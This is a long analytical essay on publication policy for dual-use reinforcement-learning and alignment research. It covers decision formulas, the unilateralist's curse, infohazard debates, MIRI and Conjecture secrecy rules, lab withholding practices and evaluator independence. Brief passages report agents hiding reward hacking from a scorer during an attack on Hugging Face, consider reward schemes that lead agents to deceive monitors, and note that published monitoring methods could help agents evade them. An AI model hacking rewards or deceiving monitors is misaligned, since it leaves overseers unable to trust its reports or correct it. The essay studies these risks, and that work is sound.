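The bottom row is more hopeful than it would be for misuse, because a developer who is afraid of losing control wants a new safeguard to work, whereas someone planning misuse would try to defeat it. Only a handful of companies would have to install it. But the pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter designed gives up some reward and keeps asking for help, and a company in a race might decide that it can't accept either drawback. In that case, persuading companies to use the safeguard would be harder than distributing it.

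What an author should withhold also depends on who might cause harm. If the worry is misuse, it makes sense to publish the idea and withhold the code or the weights, because that stops less capable attackers. But a frontier developer can write its own code and pay for its own training. The insight saves it the most time, so a paper that explains the insight and withholds the code gives little protection if the developer is the worry.

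The framework also doesn't account for the agent itself. A company might use a published method for spotting reward hacking, but the same paper could end up in the next model's training data. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, and more accurate knowledge of how the scorer worked might have helped them. Anyone deciding whether to publish work on monitoring should therefore consider whether the monitor still works once the agent knows about it.

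### One decision in numbers

The acceleration formula gives the cost of publishing, and a similar product gives the benefit to safety research. Publishing is worthwhile if

$$\lambda \times p \times T \times w \;<\; q \times S \times v$$

The left side is the acceleration formula multiplied by λ, the number of months of safety progress that would make up for losing one month before dangerous agents arrive. As before, *p* is the chance that frontier developers lack the result. On the right, *q* is the chance that safety researchers lack it, *S* is the number of months until they would otherwise have it, and *v* is the number of months of safety progress they gain from each month of earlier access.

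A hypothetical theory paper contains a result that developers would otherwise find within six months, and *w* is 0.02. There is an 80% chance that safety researchers lack the result and would otherwise wait twelve months for it, and *v* is 0.01. Publishing gives them 0.8 × 12 × 0.01 = 0.096 months of progress, or about three days. The loss from publishing is λ × *p* × 6 × 0.02 months. Publishing is therefore better only if *p* is below 0.8 when λ = 1, or below 0.4 when λ = 2.

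The choice of λ therefore matters a lot. Byrnes says in *“Endgame safety” for AGI* that bringing the final stage of AI development forward by some number of years is like having every safety researcher hibernate for that long. On that view, bringing it forward by a month loses a full month of the field's work, so λ is at least 1. It would be higher if governments and companies could also have used that month to prepare.

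*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* discusses Paul Christiano's guess that λ is about 10. If so, the theory paper should stay private unless *p* is below 0.08. But Christiano was estimating the effect of the whole field. He also guessed that safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of all AI researchers, and that their work speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as it would if they aimed at capabilities directly. Multiplying the three guesses puts the harm from safety research at 1% to 10% of its benefit. That average is reassuring about the field, but it is weak evidence about a single paper, whose readers might nearly all be builders.

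There is also an argument for a low λ, or even a negative one. A commenter on Byrnes's post supposed that AI will soon do most AI research and that one of the three leading developers is devoted to safety. About a third of the automated research might go to safety if automation began at once, but only an eighth if it began two years later, with five more companies in the race. The argument holds only if the early systems are good at safety research and safe to use, and the commenter admitted that it rests on several such assumptions.

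The advice to ignore other people's publications affects *T*. Suppose another university is about to publish the theorem, so developers would get it in six months, but they would need 24 months to find it on their own. An author who follows Shevlane and Dafoe sets *T* to 24 months, which lowers the threshold for *p* from 0.8 to 0.2 if λ = 1 and *S* stays at twelve months. An author who wants to know only what this one decision will change should use six months. Both calculations are correct, but Shevlane and Dafoe's is the right one for choosing a rule that everyone will follow.

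An author can find out about a few of these inputs. A literature search shows whether the result is already public, and safety researchers can say whether they have it and would use it. Employees of frontier developers know whether their company has it, but usually can't say. The author learns *T* only if somebody else later finds the same result and announces it. Nobody can measure λ, *w* or *v*, because that would require comparing the world with one in which the author chose differently. *The Security Mindset* calls hard numbers for such a model "essentially impossible to conjure".

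The arithmetic is still of some use because only the ratio of *w* to *v* affects the decision. An author doesn't have to estimate either number, only judge whether builders or safety researchers would gain more from a month's head start. If *v* were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the threshold for *p* at λ = 1 would fall to 0.08. If *v* were 0.1, publishing would be the better choice whatever *p* was.

An answer can also go out of date. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* points out that whether a piece of research is good or bad depends on what else people have discovered. It compares research to a game in which players unlock technologies faster when they have the prerequisites. A theorem about planning over very long horizons might be useless to developers today but valuable once they know how to keep an agent learning after deployment.

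### Ten people with the same result

So far the author has been the only person deciding. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. If each relies on personal judgement, they will take the action too often, even if they all want the best for the group.

Suppose ten researchers hold the same harmful result, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, likens this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024),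 in *It Only Takes One*, give the real example of a team that synthesised the horsepox virus and published its genome, although other researchers might have refrained because of the biosecurity risk.

The usual remedies are to talk to the other researchers who have the result before acting, to decide as a group, or to make a custom of deferring to the others' views. If the ten researchers voted and published only with at least six in favour, the harmful result would be published about once in 6,800 cases. The calculation assumes that their errors are independent. If all ten are wrong in the same way about what frontier developers know, a vote is no better than one opinion.

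A researcher who can't contact the others can still reason about what they think. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* observes that one person's decision to publish makes a difference only if nobody else would publish. If the other nine have examined the result and all chosen not to publish, they presumably think it is harmful. If the odds start even and each researcher is right nine times out of ten, one favourable opinion against nine unfavourable ones puts the odds that the result is harmful at about 43 million to 1.

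In practice, silence is much weaker evidence. The others may never have had the idea or may still be writing it up. And if all ten reason this way, they will also keep quiet about a useful result, each mistaking the others' caution for a judgment that it is dangerous. A rule that requires everyone's consent can also suppress useful results. If each of the ten has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a useful result dangerous, at least one will veto it 65% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to conformity for this reason, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle.

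Holding back also does less good when more people might have the result. Suppose only two groups could have proved a theorem, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing it. It then gets out 19% of the time, and one group's restraint cuts that to 10%. If fifty groups have found a trick for RL training, the same error rate means it gets out 99.5% of the time, and one group's restraint makes almost no difference. The curse is therefore worst when many groups have the result, and then only a rule that binds many of them would help.

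### The dispute over information hazards

All of this assumes that the author has something dangerous. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, thinks that AI safety researchers assume this far too readily. Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, once favoured secrecy but turned against it after seeing how it worked. He had often heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous, and later learned that it had been in the machine learning literature for years with mixed results. He adds that researchers can't easily publish failed experiments, so an idea that seems untried may be one that several doctoral students have already tried without success.

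Millidge accepts that information hazards exist, and says that anyone who found a way to speed up training a hundredfold should in general keep it quiet. But he would allow the label only where there is strong evidence that an idea meets four tests:

1. It advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
2. It works on real systems at scale.
3. The field doesn't already know it.
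4. It has no particular value for safety.

Almost all theory in general RL would fail the first two tests, so Millidge would let people publish it. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, might have passed all four just before DeepSeek published it.

Byrnes replied that the tests might have improved matters where Millidge worked, but that they make a poor general rule. He objected particularly to the requirement that an idea already works at scale. He compared present systems to aeroplanes and dangerous AI to a rocket that nobody has built. Rocket fuel would be a big step towards the rocket but wouldn't improve any aeroplane. His own example is neuroscience, where he thinks obscure theorists may be working out pieces of a recipe for powerful AI without producing anything impressive. The objection also applies to general RL theory. If dangerous AI turns out to be AIXI-like, a test based on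 today's language models will clear every component for publication until somebody puts them together.

Byrnes also thinks the decision is about what to say, to whom and in what setting. An unknown person who correctly guesses the next breakthrough does little harm, because people make such guesses all the time and nobody listens. The same guess could matter if it came from a keynote speaker or with ready-to-run code.

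Byrnes would replace the test about safety value with the question of whether capabilities researchers will work the idea out and publish it anyway before AI becomes dangerous. If they will, the author can often just wait and work on something else. If the idea was wrong, waiting loses nothing. In his post on the endgame, Byrnes imagines knowing a secret piece of knowledge that is a key ingredient of artificial general intelligence and would also let a colleague develop an alignment idea. He would keep it from the colleague until somebody else published it, since there is plenty of other safety work to do meanwhile. He could tell the colleague privately, but the colleague may intend to publish, and Byrnes considers secrets a mess he would rather not impose on people.

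Waiting looks better in the invented example if developers find the theorem after six months and publish it, because safety researchers then wait six months for it instead of twelve. The benefit of publishing now is then only 0.048 months, and at λ = 1 the threshold for *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

But developers may not publish. Byrnes answers that the developer's own safety team could then work on the alignment idea, and that a company whose rivals lack the knowledge could go slower. This would be hard for the company, because secrecy may gain it little time for safety work. OpenAI kept its method for o1 private, and DeepSeek matched the model four months later. Byrnes's advice is also in tension with other parts of the same post, where he agrees with Soares that adding people doesn't speed up conceptual research and expects researchers in the final stage to be desperately short of time.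 If the alignment idea needs years of thought, its author should start before somebody publishes the missing ingredient.

### Authors as judges of their own work

Millidge argues that secrecy not only leaves mistakes uncorrected but also rewards exaggeration, because people who claim to have a hazardous idea seem both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. He doubts that the common remedy, having a circle of trusted insiders review such ideas, would work, because the insiders would soon have too many to review. He also expects that most good ideas would come from outside the circle.

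His evidence comes from his own experience and may be skewed. People probably told him about "hazardous" ideas only after those ideas had come to seem harmless, so he can't tell from them how many dangerous ones stayed secret. The decision is also hard in practice, because the author has to test a training method to find out whether it works, and so whether it is a hazard at all. If the test succeeds, a speculation that builders would have ignored becomes a result they would want.

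*The Security Mindset* describes the opposite error. A researcher developing an idea thinks it could matter for alignment, but when it is time to publish, dismisses the risk because the idea probably isn't very good. In the formula, the researcher uses a high *v* and a low *w* only because both favour publishing. If a result is too obscure for builders to notice, safety researchers may not notice it either.

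That post's author later retreated from it, having been too new to the field to judge how hazardous anything was. Neel Nanda, who works on understanding the inner workings of neural networks, had commented that newcomers wildly overestimate the harm their publications could do, and that the anxiety drives some of them away. He wrote that even the advice to consult someone senior has a drawback, because many people would be too nervous to ask. This is a good argument for students to publish their first projects without much agonising. It applies less to experienced researchers, who are more likely to find something that matters and have colleagues to consult.

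Better records would help everyone judge whether to withhold a result. The writer niplav has sketched a scheme that would pay people for not publishing. A researcher writes down the dangerous idea, computes a cryptographic hash of the text (a short code that identifies it without revealing it) and deposits the hash with an organisation. If somebody else later publishes the idea, the researcher sends in the text, and the organisation checks it against the hash. The payment would rise with the danger of the idea and the time it stayed secret, and fall with the number of people who had found it.

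niplav calls the scheme "Bad IDEA", partly because it would reward people for seeking out dangerous ideas. Still, niplav thinks its advantages outweigh its disadvantages for research on AI capabilities, though not for biosecurity. Even without the payments, the deposits would show how often several people hold the same result and how long it takes others to find it. Those are two of the quantities that authors now have to guess.

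### Questions to answer before posting

1. Who could build something with this result that they can't build now? This is the attacker's ability to use the knowledge. If the answer is a frontier developer, withholding the code will make little difference.
2. How long would those people need to find it for themselves? This is independent discovery, or *T*. An author who is choosing a rule for the whole field should leave out the chance that another university will publish first.
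3. Which safety project would use the result, and what would its members do while they waited? This is the defender's side, *q*, *S* and *v*. If no project comes to mind, the safety benefit is probably small, and if the members have other good work, waiting costs little.
4. Does a fix exist for the danger that the result brings closer, and would a company in a hurry pay for it? This covers both the availability of a solution and how far it would spread.
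5. Would a smaller release keep most of the safety value? A proof that a training method fails can often stand without the settings that make the method work, so different readers benefit from different parts.
6. How many other people probably have the result, and have any of them decided against publishing it? This is the unilateralist's curse. A known refusal is strong evidence and deserves a conversation, while silence from people who may never have had the idea is very weak evidence.
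7. Does the abstract claim more for the result than the estimate of risk assumes? This checks the author's own bias. If the abstract promises a large advance in long-term planning, *w* should be large too.

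## What do AI laboratories and safety groups publish and withhold now?

Researchers who work for an organisation seldom have full control over what they publish, because their employer usually has rules about it. Two safety groups, MIRI and Conjecture, have explained their rules in detail. The large AI companies have said less about theirs, so outsiders have to infer much of their practice from what they release.

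### MIRI's private research

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. AI researchers routinely post papers online before peer review. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction it had seen in the debate about openness.

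MIRI was working on what it called deconfusion, which means clarifying concepts such as "optimization" until researchers can state the alignment problem precisely. It couldn't predict what else a clearer concept might make possible, and it illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, shows how large an error could be but doesn't make any calculation faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. MIRI would want to spread results like interval arithmetic as widely as possible, but publishing results like probability theory might start new lines of capability research, perhaps five or ten years later. It therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

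MIRI also considered the argument from short timelines, which AIXI Labs now gives as its main reason for publishing. MIRI decided not to rely on it because its staff disagreed about timelines and it didn't want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

Some of MIRI's reasons for withholding research had little to do with danger. Its researchers said that they shied away from ideas that might help AI developers, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The new rule let them share an idea with colleagues and decide later whether to publish it. MIRI also thought that explaining half-formed ideas took a lot of time and helped few outsiders. It would have had some reason to publish little even if none of its findings could speed up AI.

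The institute expected secrecy to make it substantially harder to recruit researchers, get criticism from outsiders and show donors that its work deserved support. It still expected secrecy to speed up its research overall.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that its main private project had "largely failed", and gave slow progress as one reason for losing hope in it. The project had tried to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the standard methods of machine learning. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory, and he didn't list secrecy as a possible cause. Nobody ran the same project in the open, so its failure is weak evidence against secrecy. Still, the large speed-up that MIRI had hoped for from secrecy didn't save the project.

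Outsiders also learned little from the failure. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that, for some research areas, nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it failed. Another group working on the same problem could easily repeat MIRI's mistakes.

MIRI did publish some work during this period, including some close to general RL. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the true environment may not match any of your hypotheses. That matters for safety because the guarantees for agents like Mentee assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate, worked with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind on how an agent could manipulate the process by which it learns its reward function, and how to prevent this. These examples show that a group with a strong default of secrecy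 was willing to release some RL theory. MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative, so we can't infer that it considered such theory harmless in general.

In 2018 MIRI set outreach aside to concentrate on research, but by 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now aims for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Its chief executive, Malo (2024), describes the change in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* but doesn't say whether the rule still applies to the institute's remaining research.

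### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture published its policy word for word, partly so that others could hold it to its promises. The company classifies each project by who may know about it.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open the project further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Only the people on a written list | Every member of the project and the company's information hazard coordinator must agree |
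| Private | Named groups, which may include other organisations | Every member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Everyone | Nothing, and Conjecture assumes it can never take the information back |

Under Conjecture's policy, a researcher who starts a project can ask the coordinator, a senior member of the company, to make it secret. The coordinator must accept by default and justify any refusal. Conjecture also tells staff to start any technical or conceptual project as secret if it could conceivably lead to more capable AI. This is close to the proposed rule for general RL, but it applies when a project begins, before there is anything to publish. Outside reviewers are involved only when a private project is about to become public. When it released the policy, Conjecture was considering Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, as reviewers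 but hadn't confirmed anyone.

The lists exist because a secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 21%. With five people on the list, it is 77%. Conjecture therefore tells staff to share secrets only with people who need them, preferably in speech rather than in writing. It dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior managers, but promises to be lenient about mistakes.

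Conjecture's policy covers new code, techniques and theories that lead to faster training. It also covers the fact that the company is using, or is even interested in, a technique that somebody else has published, because the company worries that such news would draw attention to the technique. An employee who read a public paper on RL could therefore break the rules by telling a friend that Conjecture planned to try the method.

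Nobody has measured how many leaks Conjecture's policy prevented or how much research it slowed. Conjecture planned to ask its staff every quarter what had gone well and badly. Beren Millidge's criticism of secrecy doesn't separate the effects of the policy from those of the culture around it.

### What the large developers withhold

OpenAI's practice has changed since 2019, when it delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. GPT-2 became a well-known case of staged release, in which a developer releases increasingly powerful versions of a model over time. With o1 in 2024, OpenAI let the public use the model immediately but kept the RL method and training data private.

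In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025) reports that the company credited recent advances in RL. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, said that the same RL system had helped train the ChatGPT Agent product and a model that came second in a programming final after writing code for almost ten hours. A rule on general RL would be meant to cover a training system that works across such different tasks. But OpenAI didn't explain how the system worked or answer questions about the model's design, its training data or the cost of each solution.

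In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model. According to the Tom's Hardware article *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, the company withheld the model's name and the prompts that produced the results, although its own mathematical advisers had recommended releasing them. Mathematicians could read the proofs without learning how to build or operate a system that finds them.

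Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely publishes work on AI capabilities because it wants to avoid speeding up progress, according to Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. It has also said that it judges each release separately, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of acceleration, and has a formal review for difficult cases. Of the big companies' stated positions, this comes closest to the proposed default. But Anthropic makes the decision itself, and outsiders can't tell which RL results it has held back or how long rivals took to find them. The company also continues to sell its models, and the race to copy o1 showed how much competitors can learn from a product.

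Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has raised a similar concern. In an interview cited by Wasil and colleagues, he compared some people in AI to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material, and suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly. The company still publishes some important methods, but sometimes late. It announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, and Scientific American reports that more than a year passed before a peer-reviewed journal published the methods. Peer review may explain part of the delay. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, blames commercial interest for the secrecy that often surrounds AI proofs.

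### Safety or commerce?

A company that fears dangerous agents and a company that fears its competitors will both tend to keep quiet about a good RL method. If they are equally likely to do so, an observer can't infer a company's motive from its silence, and needs evidence that is more likely under one motive than the other.

If a company briefs a rival's safety team about a new RL method it hasn't published, that is evidence that it is withholding the method for safety rather than commercial reasons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety-minded company would give such a briefing 30% of the time and a purely commercial company 5% of the time. A briefing would then multiply the odds of a safety motive by six. Not giving one would lower those odds by only about a quarter, because even a safety-minded company might worry that the rival's safety team would pass the method on to colleagues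 who build models.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that they looked for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and behaviour that could undermine oversight, and relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. Anthropic's testers could study how OpenAI's o3 behaved without learning how OpenAI had trained it. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon afterwards, alleging that OpenAI had broken the terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. It seems that safety concerns led the companies to cooperate and competition limited how far they went.

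Results that are either dangerous or profitable, but not both, would reveal more about a company's motives. A theorem about planning over very long horizons may be impossible to sell today and still bring dangerous agents closer, so withholding it would be some evidence of a safety motive. A trick that makes a chatbot more polite may be worth a lot of money and pose little danger, so a company that cared only about safety could publish it. Outsiders rarely find out what a company has decided not to publish, but a private record of withheld results, opened later to an auditor, would make it much easier to test motives this way.

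MIRI is the clearer case of withholding research for safety, since it had no product to protect. But it also withheld research so that it could work without interruption.

OpenAI publicly credited RL for both o1 and the olympiad result while withholding the details. Conjecture, by contrast, would treat even the news that it was using a technique as a hazard. If OpenAI had wanted to delay everyone else, it would have had good reason to hide the role of RL too. It also cited competitive advantage when it hid o1's raw reasoning. This suggests that commercial interests explain much of its silence about RL methods, though safety may still matter for particular decisions.

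Wasil and colleagues point out that publishing can help commercially by attracting investors and talented researchers, so a company like Anthropic gives up some of that benefit when it withholds a paper. This makes its claim that it withheld the paper for safety somewhat more believable. But withholding also keeps the method from competitors, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it gains more than it loses.

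The motive for withholding research affects how long it stays secret and who can see it. A developer that withholds a method for commercial reasons may publish it as soon as that becomes profitable, whether or not the method has become safer. Commercial secrecy also keeps information from regulators and safety researchers, whom a safety policy would have reason to inform. Under either motive, the frontier developer that found the method can keep using it. If that developer is the one most likely to build a dangerous agent, withholding its paper removes very little of the danger.

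### OpenAI's slow release of a proof

Two disputes in October 2026, neither about publishing RL research, made the question of who controls disclosure more concrete. In the first, mathematicians and physicists criticised how OpenAI released results its models had produced.

Early that month, OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts at once. The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, a professional body that opposes commercial AI in mathematics, called this a demonstration of power, not scholarship. Tom's Hardware adds that some explanations made no sense and that OpenAI soon had to make corrections and retractions. At that point, critics were complaining that the company had released too much before checking it.

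On 26 October, OpenAI tried three methods of release for its next results. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three 'major' scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* describe these methods.

| Subject | What OpenAI released | Who would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, including a problem about turning a needle in the smallest possible space | The model's output | Any researcher who wanted to |
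| Computer science, a disproof of a long-assumed limit on how fast algorithms can be | The model's output | An outside group led by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi |
| Physics, a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory | An announcement | Five physicists led by David Gross, who would also handle the release |

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and the claimed proof was meant to make it mathematically rigorous. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on a Columbia University blog that is fiercely critical of OpenAI, quotes the company's timetable. OpenAI's models produced a written proof on 9 September, and the company then waited until 16 October for a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The physicists said they wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

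There was good reason for caution. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper didn't contain the same proof. Hansen thought the code probably solved the problem. But this case also supports openness, because outsiders found the mismatch only after OpenAI had released both the code and the paper.

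The physicists said they were satisfied on 10 November and published about a million lines of Lean code. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they kept back the 1,147-page written proof and gave no reason. They said they did not claim to understand the proof fully. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, on the same Columbia blog, reports that within hours other groups were using AI agents to derive similar explanations from the code. The physicists released the rest later that month. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* quotes them acknowledging "a good deal of controversy about this decision".

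The blog's author thinks OpenAI greatly overstated the result, and objects that secrecy made the claim impossible to challenge. OpenAI had already announced its proof, so withholding the document prevented readers from checking an unreliable claim but didn't stop it from spreading. A researcher who advertises what an RL method can do but withholds the method creates the same problem.

OpenAI chose which problems to attempt, which experts to invite and when to make the announcement, but it handed the decision about the physics material to people outside the company. Its mathematical advisers called for immediate release but could not require it. Public criticism eventually changed the physicists' minds, and it was possible because everyone knew that the proof existed. If a developer keeps an RL method entirely private, nobody outside can campaign for its release.

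Partial disclosure can also reveal what was withheld, as happened when the proof was reconstructed from the Lean code. An RL recipe would normally take longer than a few hours to reconstruct, because it needs experiments. Pure theory in general RL doesn't need them, so it may be as easy to reconstruct as the proof was.

### What outside evaluators may publish

The second dispute concerned reports about the companies' own models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

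The companies were negotiating over embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices. They worried that these evaluators might later take trade secrets to a competitor. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. Another would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time.

By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in at least some of the talks. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

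These replies leave open who decides what counts as confidential. A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Someone with knowledge of past dealings said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. This overlap is likely to include training methods. For example, if a developer's reward scheme encouraged an agent to deceive its monitors, that scheme might be a trade secret. The evaluator could report the deception but might not be free to say what caused it.

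A developer can also influence a report without rejecting any of it, because the developer controls what the evaluators see. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The work took six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and the two groups changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

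METR and Redwood stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually received, and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that AI executives signed in September supports independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work, so each developer still chooses its evaluators and negotiates the terms with them.

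## Can withholding be reconciled with open science, and would it hold?

Withholding research conflicts with habits that most scientists regard as part of doing science properly. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that discoveries belong to the whole scientific community, and that scientists can claim only recognition for making them. Publication shares the result with the community and credits the author. It also lets strangers look for mistakes and newcomers learn a field without knowing anybody in it.

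Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, add a political reason for openness. If researchers share less, a few wealthy groups and nations may gain disproportionate control over AI. But the paper also points out that AI researchers are less open than they sometimes claim, since few always release systems that other people can run. It suggests treating release as a set of choices about what to share, when, and with whom, each of which does a different kind of damage.

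| Form of withholding | Checking | Credit | Use by other researchers | Training of newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the finding without the recipe | Hard, unless readers can reproduce the finding another way | Mostly intact | Slower | They learn what is possible but not how to do it |
| Publish after a delay | Postponed | At risk if somebody else publishes first | Postponed | They study older methods |
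| Share with chosen readers | A few people, who may think alike | Only within the circle | Only within the circle | Depends on whom they know |
| Keep private | Colleagues only | None outside the organisation | None | Only for those it hires |

Leaving out the method does the most damage in theoretical work, because the only evidence for a theorem is its proof. Withholding a paper also harms doctoral students more than professors, because a student with no publications may not get a job.

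### What researchers say they would accept

The best evidence of what the field would tolerate is several years old. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 completed at least part of the survey (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should review work before publishing it (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Those who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to agree.

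The question defined review as a strong norm or policy of serious, informed discussion about the ethics of publishing. Someone could support such review and still expect nearly every paper to be published. When Zhang and colleagues asked about sharing, 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, and only 22% said the same of the trained model. Respondents were therefore least willing to withhold the description of methods, which helps a frontier developer most.

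The 17% who responded worked in universities more often than those who didn't respond, and had less influential publication records. They answered a few months after OpenAI delayed GPT-2's release, when the best-known reason for withholding AI work was to prevent misuse by outsiders. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, Katja Grace and colleagues found that 70% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, close to the 68% that Zhang and colleagues found. Grace and colleagues published no comparable figure for review before publication, so it is unclear whether support for review has risen since companies began training language models heavily with RL.

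### What the conference checklist asks

NeurIPS already makes authors answer questions about harm. In 2020 it began requiring authors to include a statement about their paper's impact, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advisers reviewed them. Authors now complete a checklist, which includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse.

A paper from November 2026 shows how little RL researchers have to do to answer the question about safeguards. In *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study agents that have to cooperate with teammates they have never met and can't control. They derive a training method from the mathematics of dividing the gains from cooperation, and report that it improves learning on standard benchmarks. They also released their code and included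 two algorithm templates that work with existing RL methods. They answered that the safeguards question didn't apply because the work was "mainly about theoretical aspects".

This answer follows the rules, because the question concerns released data and models, and the paper releases neither a powerful trained system nor a risky dataset. Under the guidance on broader impacts, authors also needn't mention that a generic method for optimising neural networks could help people train deepfake generators faster. Nearly all research on general RL is generic in this sense. Wang and colleagues discussed harms elsewhere in the paper, including unpredictable behaviour in safety-critical settings when the assumptions about cooperation fail. But the form had no question about whether better teamwork among unfamiliar agents might speed the development of dangerous agents.

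Other parts of the checklist push authors towards disclosure by requiring them to say whether they have given enough detail to reproduce the main results and whether they provide the data and code. NeurIPS doesn't strictly require code, but an author who withheld a training recipe for safety would have to explain the omission to reviewers who are used to treating omissions as faults. A checklist suited to general RL could include a question about whether a method lets agents plan over longer horizons, and reviewers could accept a reasoned "yes" as grounds for leaving something out.

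### Partial release for RL

Researchers can often warn people about an agent's failure by publishing it without explaining how to build the agent. Readers of Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the silent teacher, for example, could examine the reward and the penalty without learning how to build a stronger agent. A developer that finds a failure in a frontier model could reproduce it in a weaker one and publish that version. Others could then check the finding, but this approach fails when the behaviour appears only in very capable models, where the warning would be most valuable.

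Documenting the reward design is another option. In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed "reward reports", which developers would keep updating to record what an RL system optimises and how it behaves after release. For a general agent, the report could state what earns reward, which program or person computes it, whether the agent can affect that program, and which exploits the developer has seen. Someone with this information could judge how closely the system resembles the box and the camera.

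The reward can also be a large part of the training recipe, as it was for DeepSeek-R1, whose simple rules for scoring answers were easy to copy. An author could describe weaknesses in the reward but omit the tasks and settings. This works better for a system with an elaborate reward than for one whose main finding is that a simple reward is enough.

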